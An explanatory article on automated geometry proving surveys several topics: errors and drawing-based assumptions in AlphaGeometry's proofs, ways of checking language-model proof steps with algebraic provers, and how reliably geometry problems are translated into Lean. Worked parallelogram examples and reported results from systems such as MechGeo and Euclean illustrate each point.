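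Other proofs are much harder to read. Newclid's proof of the first problem from 2008 has more than 100 numbered steps, many of which only establish that two names refer to the same line. *LeanGeo* (2025) prints AlphaGeometry's proof of the first problem from 2000, in which a single line can cite five earlier facts. It contrasts this with a Lean proof that has named parts, such as one showing that T is the midpoint of AB. A person would probably find the Lean proof easier to remember, because it shows which facts matter most.

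Some proofs are easy to check but give little idea of how anyone could have found them. One problem on the 2009 IMO shortlist is to prove that a triangle is equilateral if three particular points inside it form an equilateral triangle. Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of solutions by calculation or by contradiction. AlphaGeometry2 found a proof that uses only angles and ratios, but it adds 13 points to the figure, most of them centres of circles. Chervonyi and colleagues expect that most people would never have tried adding those points.

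### Mistakes in published proofs

Because AlphaGeometry's proofs are readable, people have been able to find mistakes in them. Duan and colleagues found one in the proof for the first problem from 2020. Step 9 starts from ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE, and concludes that ∠(PO, AM) = ∠(DO, AZ). This requires ∠ONM and ∠ONE to be equal, so M, N and E would have to lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming error. Because of the mistake, they credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25. An IMO gold medallist checked the proofs from their own system, HAGeo, by hand.

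Sicca and colleagues found a different problem when they noticed that AlphaGeometry's engine, even without the language model, could produce different proofs of the same theorem from one run to the next. The engine drew each figure with random coordinates. Its rules for similar and congruent triangles depended on whether the corners of both triangles ran in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. The engine checked this in the drawing but didn't state it in the proof. Some other steps used rules that were in the code but not in any list.

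The published proof for Problem 2 from 2009 uses an extra point D where two circles meet. The circles meet at two points, and the program picked one at random without recording which. Steps 11 and 15 of the proof are equalities between angles. If you take the other point, step 11 is false for full angles, and step 15 is false however you define an angle. Sicca and colleagues also found that the engine can't solve the problem with the other point. D isn't part of the problem, so the proof can use whichever point works, but it has to specify which one.

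The drawing can also hide a missing hypothesis. If the goal is false in a drawing, Newclid discards the drawing and tries new random coordinates, up to 10,000 times. The original engine retried without limit. Redrawing is useful because the language can't express some hypotheses, such as a point being inside a triangle, and a new drawing will often satisfy them anyway. But a statement that is false for many figures can also get a drawing in which it is true. If a proof follows, nothing in the formal statement shows that the proof covers only some of the figures.

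Sicca and colleagues thought that this would put Problem 6 from 2008 out of reach. The problem involves two circles whose four common tangents cross in six points, and the theorem is true for only one of those points. The language can't specify which one, so they argued that any proof would apply equally to the other five and would have to be wrong. But Duan and colleagues later published a proof by HAGeo, and TongGeometry has solved the problem too. The provers probably succeeded because conditions read off the drawing, such as the orientation of triangles, are enough to tell the six points apart.

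### The dispute over the circle rule

In July 2025, a user started a thread called *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* on the Lean community's forum. The user objected to AlphaGeometry's reliance on drawings and called one of its rules false. The rule is that if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, the angle from PA to PB equals the angle from QA to QB.

The objection is correct for ordinary angles. Let A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and P = (−1, 0) be points on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, and let Q be the midpoint of the short arc between A and B. Then angle APB is 45°, but angle AQB is 135°.

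AlphaGeometry uses full angles, however, and for those the rule is true. To see why, describe each point on the circle by its angle around the centre, with A at α, B at β and P at θ. A chord is perpendicular to the radius that passes midway between its ends, so the lines have these directions:

- PA: (α + θ)/2 + 90°
- PB: (β + θ)/2 + 90°

The full angle from PA to PB is the difference, (β − α)/2. It doesn't contain θ, so it is the same for every point on the circle other than A and B. In the example, α = 0° and β = 90°, so the full angle is 45° at both P and Q. The 135° at Q is the other angle between the lines QA and QB.

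Two days after the first post, the thread's author acknowledged misreading the angle predicate. The only other rule that the thread lists as wrong, about the base angles of an isosceles triangle, is also correct for full angles. The proposed correction swaps the two lines in the angle on each side of the equation, which changes the sign of both angles and leaves the equation equivalent.

The accusation was retracted, but *Euclean* (2026), which presents a system for translating geometry problems into Lean, still cites the thread and lists the circle rule as "mathematically incorrect in general configurations". *Euclean* misinterprets the rule.

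### Conditions taken from a drawing

The other complaint in the thread still applies. AlphaGeometry takes both non-degeneracy conditions and orientations from a numerical drawing, and taking orientations this way is the more serious problem.

Suppose a rule requires that A, B and C don't lie on a line, which means that a certain polynomial in their coordinates isn't zero. If the polynomial is non-zero in one figure, it can be zero only in special figures of the same family, just as a polynomial in t that isn't always zero has only finitely many roots. A single drawing where the points don't lie on a line is therefore enough to show that the condition holds generically, meaning in all but those special figures, apart from a small risk of rounding errors. Wu's method also proves theorems only generically, though it lists the exceptions.

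Orientation depends on the sign of a quantity, which can change between figures in the same family. For example, triangles ABC and ABD have the same orientation when C and D are on the same side of line AB, but not after D crosses the line. If a proof takes this condition from a drawing, it is valid only for figures with the same orientation as the drawing, unless someone shows that the hypotheses rule out the other case or proves that case separately.

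Newer engines at least show these conditions, so a reader can examine each one separately. Newclid lists matching orientations among the premises of its rules, so they appear in the proof. Chervonyi and colleagues did the same in AlphaGeometry2, which also records when it has used the drawing to determine that two points are different or that one segment is shorter than another.

To prove the conditions, an engine would need rules about order. For example, if B lies between A and C, and X is not on their line, then triangles XAB and XBC have the same orientation. Chervonyi and colleagues list dozens of rules about order and inequalities, but AlphaGeometry2 doesn't use them.

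Another option is to translate the proofs into Lean, whose kernel doesn't accept diagrams as justification. The thread's author was working on this for Newclid's proofs and expected the orientation conditions to be the hardest part. Shen and colleagues write their proofs in Lean from the start, and MechGeo has produced kernel-checked proofs for 12 of the 14 geometry statements in a set of olympiad problems. It hands some steps to a computer algebra program, and those steps are no easier to read than any other polynomial certificate.

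## Can a geometry prover check the steps of a language model's proof?

A geometry prover can check steps that can be written as equations, but the result depends on which facts it may use. If it may use everything in the problem, it accepts any true claim, even when the proof gives a wrong reason for it. Limiting it to the facts that the proof cites catches wrong reasons, but also makes it reject some steps that any reader would accept.

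### Turning steps into small theorems

You first split the proof into claims and note the reason the proof gives for each one. You then translate the claims and reasons into the prover's language, which can introduce mistakes, just as translating a whole problem can. The prover can then treat each claim as a small theorem. In a truth check, the theorem's hypotheses are those of the original problem, while in an inference check they are only the facts the proof cites for that claim.

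Take the parallelogram ABCD again, whose diagonals cross at O, and suppose a model's proof contains this line:

AO = OC because O lies on AC.

The claim passes the truth check, because it's the theorem that Wu's method proved earlier. For the inference check, the only hypothesis is h₄ = 0, where h₄ = u₃x₄ − u₂x₃. Dividing the conclusion g by h₄ gives

u₃·g − 2u₂·h₄ = (u₂² + u₃²)(2x₃ − u₃)

The remainder on the right isn't the zero polynomial, so the step fails. It would be zero if 2x₃ = u₃, meaning O is half as high as C, but O can lie on AC at any height.

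A single counterexample confirms this. Let C = (6, 2) and put O at (0, 0), the same point as A. Then O lies on AC, but g, which stands for AO² − OC², is −36 − 4 = −40, so AO and OC are not equal. Anyone can check this without trusting the prover. The coordinates are real, so the failure isn't a side effect of allowing complex numbers.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it grades models that must name the equations justifying each proof step. It keeps separate counts of steps that no available equations can justify and steps that can be justified, but not by the equations the model named.

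### Too strict and too lenient

The inference check can also reject a correct step. Suppose a proof has established AO = OC and continues, "so O is the midpoint of AC". The step also relies on O lying on AC, which the problem states, but the proof cites only AO = OC. If A = (0, 0) and C = (6, 2), the point (2, 4) is equally far from both but is not their midpoint. The prover finds this counterexample or a similar one and rejects the step.

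Giving the prover all the problem's hypotheses at every step would avoid this, but it would also let "AO = OC because O lies on AC" pass, since the hypotheses imply AO = OC. The prover would again be checking whether each statement is true, rather than whether it follows from the reason given. A compromise is to add hypotheses only after a step fails, and to report which ones the prover needed. The midpoint step needs one obvious addition, while the faulty step needs the theorem's other three hypotheses.

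An experiment outside geometry suggests that extra facts can cause problems. *ProofFlow* (2025) translates ordinary proofs into Lean one step at a time, and normally gives the translating model only the earlier steps that the current one depends on. When given all earlier steps instead, weaker models wrote valid Lean code more often, but the resulting proofs often had an inconsistent logical structure.

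A strong prover can also accept a step that skips the whole proof. The line "AO = OC because ABCD is a parallelogram and O is where its diagonals cross" passes the inference check, but its reason is just the list of hypotheses, so it restates the theorem without proving it. An algebraic prover can verify the whole theorem in one computation, so passing its check doesn't show that a step is small. The checker must also limit the size of each step, for example by allowing only one application of a listed rule.

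*Magenta* (2026) addresses a related gap in solutions to the 2026 IMO. Its system writes both an ordinary solution and a Lean proof, but the Lean proof might leave out part of the written argument. A final judge therefore compares the two and marks the solution as incomplete if it contains an argument missing from the Lean proof, even though Lean has accepted the theorem.

### Circular proofs

A proof can pass both checks at every step and still prove nothing. For example:

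1. O is the midpoint of AC, because ABCD is a parallelogram and O is the midpoint of BD.
2. O is the midpoint of BD, because ABCD is a parallelogram and O is the midpoint of AC.

Both claims are true, so they pass the truth check. They also follow from the facts cited for them. In a parallelogram, A + C = B + D if you add the points coordinate by coordinate, and

A + C − 2O = (A + C − B − D) + (B + D − 2O)

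The first bracket is zero for a parallelogram, and the second is zero if O is the midpoint of BD, so the left side is zero, which is claim 1. Rearranging the identity gives claim 2. But the proof never uses the fact that O lies on the diagonals. If you move O to A, both claims become false, but both inferences remain valid.

*Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes the same situation in a proof assistant, where two lemmas each have a valid proof that assumes the other. Neither lemma is proved until one of them has a proof that doesn't depend on the other.

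A separate check of the order of dependence fixes this. The checker first crosses out every claim whose reasons are all hypotheses of the problem. It then crosses out every claim whose reasons are all hypotheses or claims already crossed out, and repeats this step until it can cross out no more. Any claims that remain depend on one another or on something the proof never established. In the example above, the checker can't cross out either claim.

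Some apparent loops are not mistakes in the proof. A proof by contradiction starts by denying its conclusion, but *DAG-Math* (2025) points out that this assumption belongs to a separate branch that closes when the contradiction appears. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) advises anyone who finds a loop to check first whether they have mixed up two alternative proofs, or mistaken a statement that two facts are equivalent for a claim that one is the reason for the other. If the loop remains, the paper recommends reporting it rather than quietly deleting a link.

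Language models sometimes write circular geometry proofs. In *Comparing human perception, computer-algebra, and generative AI approaches*, Kovács, Recio and colleagues (2026) list such proofs among ChatGPT's weaknesses but don't report how many they found. In their experience, ChatGPT's ideas are appropriate and its calculations correct, but the argument as a whole may be incomplete or wrong. Checking only single steps would miss some of these failures.

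### When every step has its own conditions

Algebraic provers usually certify that a step is generically true, so each step can come with its own non-degeneracy conditions. If nobody compares these conditions with the original figure, a false claim can pass the check.

Let M be the midpoint of BD in the parallelogram. Suppose a model argues that O = A because O lies on both line AC and line AM, both lines pass through A, and two lines meet in only one point.

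The conclusion is absurd, but both cited facts are true, and the inference is generically valid. To see why, put A at (0, 0) and write C = (c₁, c₂), M = (m₁, m₂) and O = (x, y). Then

m₁(c₂x − c₁y) − c₁(m₂x − m₁y) = (c₂m₁ − c₁m₂)x

The brackets on the left are zero because O lies on both lines. So x is zero unless c₂m₁ = c₁m₂, and a similar identity covers y. The prover therefore accepts the step on the condition that A, C and M don't lie on a line, but in a parallelogram these three points always lie on a line. With C = (6, 2) and M = (3, 1), for example, the factor in front of x is 6 − 6 = 0, so the identity holds for any x.

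A checker therefore has to collect the conditions from all the steps and test them on the original figure. Kovács and colleagues show that these conditions are easy to find in the certificates GeoGebra Discovery exports, because each has its own term.

If the hypotheses describe a single family of figures, as they do for the parallelogram, one figure that satisfies all the conditions is enough to show that the whole proof is generically valid.

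As with Wu's method, the combined list may exclude more figures than necessary. For example, a step that uses the slope of AC doesn't cover parallelograms in which C is directly above A. A separate proof of that case can fill this small gap in the argument.

### Checking claims on a drawing

Measuring a drawing takes much less computation. If a proof claims that two lines are perpendicular, a program can test this by calculating their directions from the coordinates. But this checks only one figure, where the claim may hold by coincidence. In the parallelogram with B = (4, 0), C = (6, 2) and D = (2, 2), BC is perpendicular to BD, because C is 2 across and 2 up from B, and D is −2 across and 2 up. If you move C to (7, 2) and D to (3, 2), the figure is still a parallelogram, but BC is no longer perpendicular to BD.

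Random coordinates make such coincidences very unlikely. You can also roughly check an inference by drawing a new figure that satisfies only the cited facts and testing the claim there. For "AO = OC because O lies on AC", you would put O at a random point on AC, and the claim would almost certainly fail.

*VeriGeo* (Duan, Liu and Xia, 2026) uses a drawing as the first of three checks on geometry problems that language models invent and solve. The program tests the solution's claims of equal angles or lengths on the drawing's coordinates. The second check turns the figure and the relations that the solution adds into equations, then uses computer algebra to test whether the equations can all hold at once. Passing this check shows that such a figure can exist, but not that the added relations follow from the problem. In a problem about a parallelogram, for example, "BC is perpendicular to BD"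 would pass because some parallelograms have this property. Only the third check examines the reasoning, and it relies on another language model.

Duan, Liu and Xia ran 450 attempts with each of five models and allowed one round of repairs after a failed check:

| Model | Passed at once | Passed after repair | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 36.0% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 20.2% | 39.1% |
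| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.2% | 30.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.6% | 32.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.4% | 9.6% | 88.0% |

These are not error rates for proofs. An attempt could also fail because of a badly drawn diagram or an impossible problem.

### Feedback from a step checker

Kovács and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers depend on how exactly people state the problem. They compared several ways of ranking classroom theorems by difficulty, including an algebraic measure based on cofactors, the size of a synthetic proof, and the opinions of students and teachers. For ChatGPT, they counted the characters in its answer but didn't check whether its claims were true or its inferences valid. The length had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.07).

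Kovács and colleagues then replaced the input, written in the format of the geometry program JGEX, with a more exact description generated by GeoGebra Discovery. The correlation with human opinion rose to 0.50, and the correlations with the synthetic and algebraic measures were 0.37 and 0.41. They also considered the new proofs more reliable. Their lists had only 14 and 10 theorems, so chance may explain part of the change. As a next step, they suggest making the model write its proofs in a strict format that another system can check.

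Sultan, Stern and Shahaf (2025), in *Towards Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs*, had already tried this with OpenAI's o1. They picked 50 school-level problems that asked for a number, such as a length, and had known solutions of up to about five steps. The model had to give the answer and a formal proof. Each step named a theorem from a fixed dictionary, along with its premises and conclusion.

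Their verifier's inference check tests whether the premises of each theorem follow from the problem and the earlier steps. In one proof, the model used a theorem that makes BCD a right-angled triangle if its angle at C is 90°, but nothing before that step had established the angle. The verifier reported the missing premise and listed the facts available so far. Circular proofs fail because a step can't use later ones, and each step can apply at most one theorem from the dictionary. At the end, the verifier also tests whether the proof determines the answer.

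The model could retry up to five times after seeing the first error, and could start afresh up to three times. In one version, the prompt contained solved examples chosen at random, and in the other, examples similar to the problem along with a shorter list of theorems. The table gives the share of problems for which the verifier accepted a proof:

| Examples in the prompt | First attempt | With retries | With retries and fresh starts |
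|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| Similar | 48% | 68% | 80% |

Feedback helped, but good examples helped more, by improving the first attempt. Most errors were in the syntax, such as a wrong argument for a theorem, and the model usually corrected these easily. Missing premises were the rarest error.

The model also often found the correct answer without giving an acceptable proof. With random examples, it found the right number for 45 of the 50 problems but gave an acceptable proof for only 26. Some of the other proofs may have been sound, since a sound argument in the wrong format also fails. Sultan and colleagues suspect that the model often had some idea of the correct proof but couldn't express it precisely.

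### How often do current models get geometry proofs wrong?

No published study seems to have used a prover to count faulty steps in geometry proofs by the leading models of 2026. The closest study tested a much smaller model and used a language model as the judge.

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had a version of Qwen2.5-7B attempt 441 hard problems 16 times each. On average, 24% of its answers were right, and for 69% of the problems at least one of the 16 was. They then selected one solution with a right answer for each of 195 problems. GPT-5.4, which was not told which answers were correct, judged whether the premises supported the reasoning. It rated 12 solutions as supported, 181 as faulty and two as uncertain. Typical errors were inventing relations and applying theorems whose conditions the figure didn't meet.

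The judge may have been too harsh in some cases, since about 12% of its objections involved facts about the figure's arrangement that the text didn't fully specify. But people who reviewed 20 of its verdicts, including all 12 favourable ones, agreed with every one. We still can't assume the result holds for stronger models, which make far fewer mistakes.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra that entered the 2026 IMO. The system used no prover and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, including full marks for the geometry problem. The system's own verifiers overrated its solutions to two other problems, and so did a separate panel of models. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the same exam, with three past medallists reviewing the grading, and Claude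 Fable 5 completed all six problems. But the exam had only one geometry problem, so these results can't provide an error rate for geometry proofs.

That problem also shows how much of a modern olympiad proof an algebraic prover could check. Its hypotheses place two points inside certain triangles and angles, which equations can't express. The solution in Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* first turns the given angles into circles, a step that depends on the arrangement of the points. After that, it uses signed lengths, so the arrangement no longer matters.

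One of its last steps is easy to certify. M and N are the midpoints of AB and AC, Y lies on the line AB, and X lies on the line AC. E is the midpoint of BY, and F is the midpoint of CX. The proof has shown that M, Y, X and N lie on a circle, and now claims that AM·ME = AN·NF. Measure positions along each line from A, and write b, y, c and x for those of B, Y, C and X. The circle gives

(b/2)·y = (c/2)·x

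ME is (b + y)/2 − b/2 = y/2, and NF is x/2 for the same reason. The claim is therefore

(b/2)·(y/2) = (c/2)·(x/2)

which is the circle equation multiplied by ½. The certificate consists of this one cofactor.

### Using the checks to train models

Developers also use geometry checkers during training, where even an imperfect check can help because nobody has to rely on its result for a particular proof. One approach is to generate correct proofs and train models on them. In *TrustGeoGen* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a program builds random figures and deduces facts from them with a list of geometric rules. The program keeps only the first derivation it finds for each fact, so a proof traced back from that fact can't be circular. A language model then puts the proof into words.

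Every step is a valid inference under the rules before the language model receives it, but the final wording gets no comparable check. Fu and colleagues produced 200,000 examples this way. Models trained on them made fewer logical errors on a separate set of problems than models trained on o1's solutions.

Another approach is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and a program rewards the good ones. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning*, trained a model called Faire that draws figures in GeoGebra while it reasons. Part of its reward depends on whether the drawing has the properties the problem requires, such as a right angle in the correct place. This checks the diagram numerically but doesn't test the argument. Faire answered 74.8% of the test problems correctly, and 65.9% when trained without this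 check. Leaving out either of two other checks, on the drawing's readability and its match with the text, lowered the score by nearly as much.

InternGeometry, the agent that solved 44 of 50 IMO problems, proposes intermediate claims, and a synthetic prover tries to derive each one from everything proved so far. During training, a claim earned a reward only if the prover derived it and the agent went on to complete the whole proof. When Zhao and colleagues let the agent add points to the figure but not propose claims, it solved 35 problems.

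Under this reward, a true claim earns nothing if the prover's rules can't derive it, and a trivial claim can earn the full reward even if the final proof doesn't use it. The agent's reasoning in ordinary language doesn't affect the reward, so training gives the agent no direct incentive to have good reasons for its claims.

An inference check would provide a reward based on the proof's steps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) uses such a reward for logic problems. For each new step, the model has to list the earlier steps it depends on, normally fewer than five, and a prover checks whether the new step follows from them. The model gets the full reward only if every step passes. In geometry, a reward this strict would also penalize sound proofs that leave an obvious fact unstated, which should teach a model to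 write such facts down.

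## How reliably can a geometry problem in words be turned into a formal statement?

Translation is not yet reliable enough to trust without checking. In a 2026 test on 43 IMO problems, a language model translated 29 into Lean correctly. In a wider set of 200 problems, human experts approved some translations that turned out to be false. A certificate covers only the formal statement, so if the translation is wrong, it can certify a valid proof of a different theorem.

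### Why geometry is easy to mistranslate

Let D lie on the side BC of a triangle ABC. Then the angles ADB and ADC add up to 180°. As Shen and colleagues point out, "D lies on BC" can mean that D is on the line through B and C, on the segment with its ends included, or strictly between B and C. Each reading gives a different Lean statement, and all three compile, which means that Lean accepts them as well-formed. With A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0), the difference looks like this:

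| Where D may be | Do the angles always add up to 180°? |
|---|---|
| Anywhere on the line | No. At D = (5, 0), both angles are 37°. |
| On the segment, ends included | No. At D = B, Lean adds 90° and 72°. |
| Strictly between B and C | Yes |

The 90° in the middle row comes from a convention. In ordinary geometry, angle ADB is undefined when D and B are the same point, but Mathlib, Lean's shared library, assigns every angle a value, and here it is 90°. This lets people mention an angle without first proving that two points are different. However, it also means that Lean accepts statements that accidentally include collapsed figures. Some other constructions do require a proof. For example, to mention a triangle's inscribed circle, you have to prove that the three corners don't lie on a line.

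Formalization is also harder when a problem's wording leaves out details that appear only in its diagram. In *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry*, Murphy, Yang and colleagues (2024) built LeanEuclid, a collection of 173 theorems with proofs in Lean. For the 125 school problems in it, they had to add such details by hand.

Even a complete problem text often doesn't specify the order of points. *LeanGeo*, which extends LeanEuclid to competition problems, includes an example in which two circles meet at K and B. A line through B meets the circles again at A and C, and the theorem is that the triangle formed by K and the two centres is similar to KAC. B may lie between A and C or outside them, and the formal statement covers both cases. The theorem is true in both, so leaving the order open only makes the proof longer. If the theorem were true in only one case, a formal statement that left the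 order open would be false.

A translator can also restrict a problem too much. *Euclean* warns that conditions meant to exclude every degenerate case may be stronger than the theorem needs, in which case the formal version covers fewer figures than the original.

### How MechGeo translates a problem

MechGeo, which Shen and colleagues released in August 2026, starts from a problem stated in words. Its language model translates the problem into GeoIR instead of writing Lean directly. GeoIR is a small language in which a problem is a list of points, constructions and assumptions, followed by one goal. It has a separate phrase for each reading of "D lies on BC". Some terms also have two versions. For example, "parallelogram" only requires the opposite sides to be parallel, while "parallelogram!" also requires that the vertices A, B and C don't lie on a line.

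A program then translates the GeoIR text into Lean using a fixed table. This step uses no language model, so any mistake in the Lean statement must come from the GeoIR text, the table or the program. The table and the program are the same for every problem, so people can check them once.

If Lean rejects the result, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to twice. If Lean accepts it, GPT-5.6 Sol compares the statement with the original problem and rates it as consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent. These ratings count as J = 1, ½ or 0 in an overall score,

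F = 0.7·J + 0.3·P

where P is the share of the statement's points that the original problem mentions. A statement passes if F is at least 0.6. Consistent statements always pass, and inconsistent ones never do. A partly consistent statement passes if at least five sixths of its points appear in the original, so MechGeo accepts some translations that its own judge considers flawed. Those that fail go back to the model, again up to twice.

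With seven language models, 96.7% of MechGeo's translations compiled, compared with 36.6% when the same models wrote Lean directly in one attempt. But a statement that compiles can still have the wrong meaning, as the table above shows.

MechGeo's prover takes only the Lean statement as input. It plans a proof and turns selected steps into polynomials using a library of lemmas. Each lemma is an equivalence between a geometric fact, such as a right angle, and an algebraic one. Lean has verified these equivalences, so they can't make a step stronger or weaker. The outside algebra programs supply cofactors only for equations that Lean's own tactics can't prove.

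The lemmas also contribute to the results. The full system proved 73 of the 231 statements. Without the algebra programs it proved 29, and without the lemmas as well it proved 19. The statements were the translations of 200 problems, plus 31 geometry statements from a collection based on the Putnam competition. Numina-Lean-Agent, a general-purpose Lean prover, proved 44 of the 231 with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the same time limit.

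The prover can also try to refute a statement, usually by looking for coordinates that satisfy all the hypotheses but not the conclusion. Lean then checks a proof that the statement is false.

### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

The 200 problems came from the IMO, *LeanGeo*, *Euclean* and the set of classical theorems that Grégoire and colleagues had certified in Coq. Claude Opus 4.8 translated them, and three experts compared each translation with the original. By majority vote, they judged 157 of the 200 faithful. The prover, now using GPT-5.6 Sol, then had two hours for each statement:

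| Experts' verdict | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 128 | 22 | 7 | 157 |
| Not faithful | 17 | 23 | 3 | 43 |
| Total | 145 | 45 | 10 | 200 |

The experts had approved 22 statements that were false. Shen and colleagues attribute this to missing conditions about order and degenerate figures, which people overlook because they picture the intended figure as they read. The table also contains 17 statements that the prover proved but the experts considered unfaithful. Lean's kernel accepted all 17 proofs, so a user who checked only that would have believed that the original problems were solved.

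The prover proved the translations of 29 of the 43 IMO problems, one of them six minutes after the time limit. A manual inspection found all 29 translations faithful. The prover refuted the other 14, then proved them all after experts repaired them.

One of the 14 was Problem 2 from 2007. ABCD is a parallelogram, and B, C, E and D lie on a circle. A line through A meets the segment DC at an interior point F, and meets the line BC at G. If EF = EG = EC, the line bisects angle DAB. The translation used the weaker version of "parallelogram", which allows flat figures, and the prover found a counterexample with D at the origin, A at (1/5, 0), B and C both at (1, 0), F and G both at (1/2, 0), and E at (3/4, 1).

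All the points except E are on the horizontal axis. You can check the hypotheses one by one:

| Hypothesis | Why the figure satisfies it |
|---|---|
| AB is parallel to CD, and AD to CB | All four corners are on the axis. |
| B, C, E and D lie on a circle | B = C leaves three different points, not on a line. |
| F is strictly between D and C | 1/2 is between 0 and 1. |
| G is on the lines AF and BC | A, F and G are on the axis, and when B = C, Lean counts every point as on "line BC". |
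| EF = EG = EC | All three lengths are √17/4. |

The conclusion is that angles DAF and FAB are equal. But A lies between D and F, so DAF is 180°, while F and B are on the same side of A, so FAB is 0°. The experts repaired the statement by adding the condition that A, B and D don't lie on a line.

People who prepare formal problems for others make similar mistakes. Lean-IMO-Bench, the set in which MechGeo proved 12 of the 14 geometry statements, contained two false ones. One placed two points of tangency on the lines AB and AC instead of on the sides of the triangle. The other involved the point other than P where two circles meet, but it allowed the circles to be identical, in which case any point on them other than P qualifies.

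### Reference translations and human judges

LeanEuclid tests whether a translation has the right meaning by comparing it with a Lean statement that a person wrote for the same problem. Its program, E3, uses SMT solvers, which are automatic provers for logic combined with arithmetic, to try to prove that each statement implies the other. E3 also looks for contradictions in the translation, because a contradictory statement implies everything.

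A program that checks translations by proving two statements equivalent should not be too powerful. Any two theorems are logically equivalent given the axioms, because each follows from the axioms alone, so a perfect prover would accept Pythagoras's theorem as a translation of the midpoint theorem. E3 works mostly with rules that don't add new points or lines to the figure, so it can usually prove only fairly obvious equivalences.

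Murphy and colleagues checked E3's results on 86 translations by hand. E3 had proved 16 of them equivalent to their references, and people agreed that those 16 were correct. It missed three other equivalent translations. Elsewhere in their experiments, Murphy and colleagues found one translation that was provably equivalent to its reference but that a person would probably not call faithful. As measured by E3, GPT-4 translated 18.9% of the theorems correctly in January 2024.

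E3 can also report which direction of the equivalence it failed to prove. For 15 of 67 rejected translations, it proved that the translation implied the reference statement, and for another 31 it could prove only the reverse. A translation that implies the reference is still useful, because proving it also proves the reference. The reverse doesn't help, since a proof of the translation may cover only a special case.

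This test needs a correct reference translation, so it is better for measuring translation programs than for checking the translation of a new problem. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) takes similar care in translating Euclid's proofs, and describes its conditions for a faithful proof as necessary but not sufficient.

For most of the 122 problems in *LeanGeo*, a language model drafted the Lean statement and two experts corrected it. The developers wrote formal proofs for 43 problems and checked the rest with two independent reviews and a test based on the statement's negation. A formal proof shows that a statement is true but not that it matches the original problem, so the reviewers' judgement was still the main evidence of a match.

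LeanEuclid and *LeanGeo* add their own geometric axioms to Lean, and Lean's kernel does not fully check the results they take from SMT solvers. *Euclean* and MechGeo avoid both problems by using Mathlib's definitions, in which points are pairs of real numbers. This makes a proof easier to trust but doesn't make the translation more accurate.

*Euclean* has the language model sketch a proof before it writes the formal statement, and this is the paper's main idea. Suppose a problem puts P on BC, and the sketch uses the fact that the areas of ABP and ACP add up to the area of ABC. This holds only if P is on the segment BC, so the sketch shows the model that the formal statement needs that condition. In a trial on 30 problems, 480 of 960 candidate statements compiled with sketching, compared with 500 of 960 without it. But when people compared the statements' meanings with the original problems,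 they found a correct statement only with sketching for seven problems, and only without it for three. The sample is small, but it suggests that the compile rate can be a misleading measure of quality.

Graduate students with experience in Lean also judged *Euclean*'s translations of 180 harder competition problems. The first translation was faithful for 49% of the problems. At least one of five translations was faithful for 73%, but this helps only if someone can pick out the faithful one. For the 15 hardest problems, the first translation was faithful only three times.

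*Euclean* also presents a collection of 177,597 translated problems, too many for people to check. Its developers ran Aristotle, an AI prover that works in Lean, on a random sample of 100. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 undecided. The other 56 were excluded because Aristotle refuted them, they had a known counterexample, or an obvious mistranslation made them trivial. *Euclean* describes the collection as candidates that need further filtering.

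### Tests from other parts of mathematics

Mei and Douglas (2026, *Beyond LLM Judge*) are translating a large reference work on special functions, such as the gamma function, into Lean. To check that the translation preserves meaning, they ask a language model to compare each Lean statement with its source and also use three other methods.

In back-translation, one model turns the Lean statement back into English without seeing the source or any code comments. Another model compares the English with the source. Separating the two jobs makes it harder for a model to explain away a discrepancy.

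In a numerical test, a program evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. For example, the gamma function satisfies Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs) when s isn't a whole number, and at s = ½ both sides equal π. If a translator wrote cos instead of sin, the right-hand side would be undefined at that point. The test can miss an error that affects only isolated points, or a translation that covers only part of the original range.

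In a vacuity test, a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

The vacuity test caught an error that every other method had missed. The source lists certain zeros of a function in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version listed them by increasing real part. No such list exists, because the zeros include ones with positive real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, and the proof that Lean accepted established nothing about the zeros.

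Mei and Douglas compared their combination with GPT-5.5 as the only judge, on three sets of translations that people had already labelled:

| Statements | Errors among accepted, combined tests | Errors among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Correct ones flagged, combined tests | Correct ones flagged, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
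| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined tests miss fewer errors but raise many more false alarms, which someone has to check. Among the graduate problems, experts who reviewed the alarms found 61 faulty statements that had originally been labelled correct. They also found 205 faults in a separate set of 617 statements from research-level projects.

The obvious numerical test of a formal statement is to draw a figure and measure it. This catches many false statements, but a program that constructs random parallelograms in the usual way will almost never put B and C at the same point. It has to look for collapsed figures deliberately to find the counterexample to the 2007 problem.

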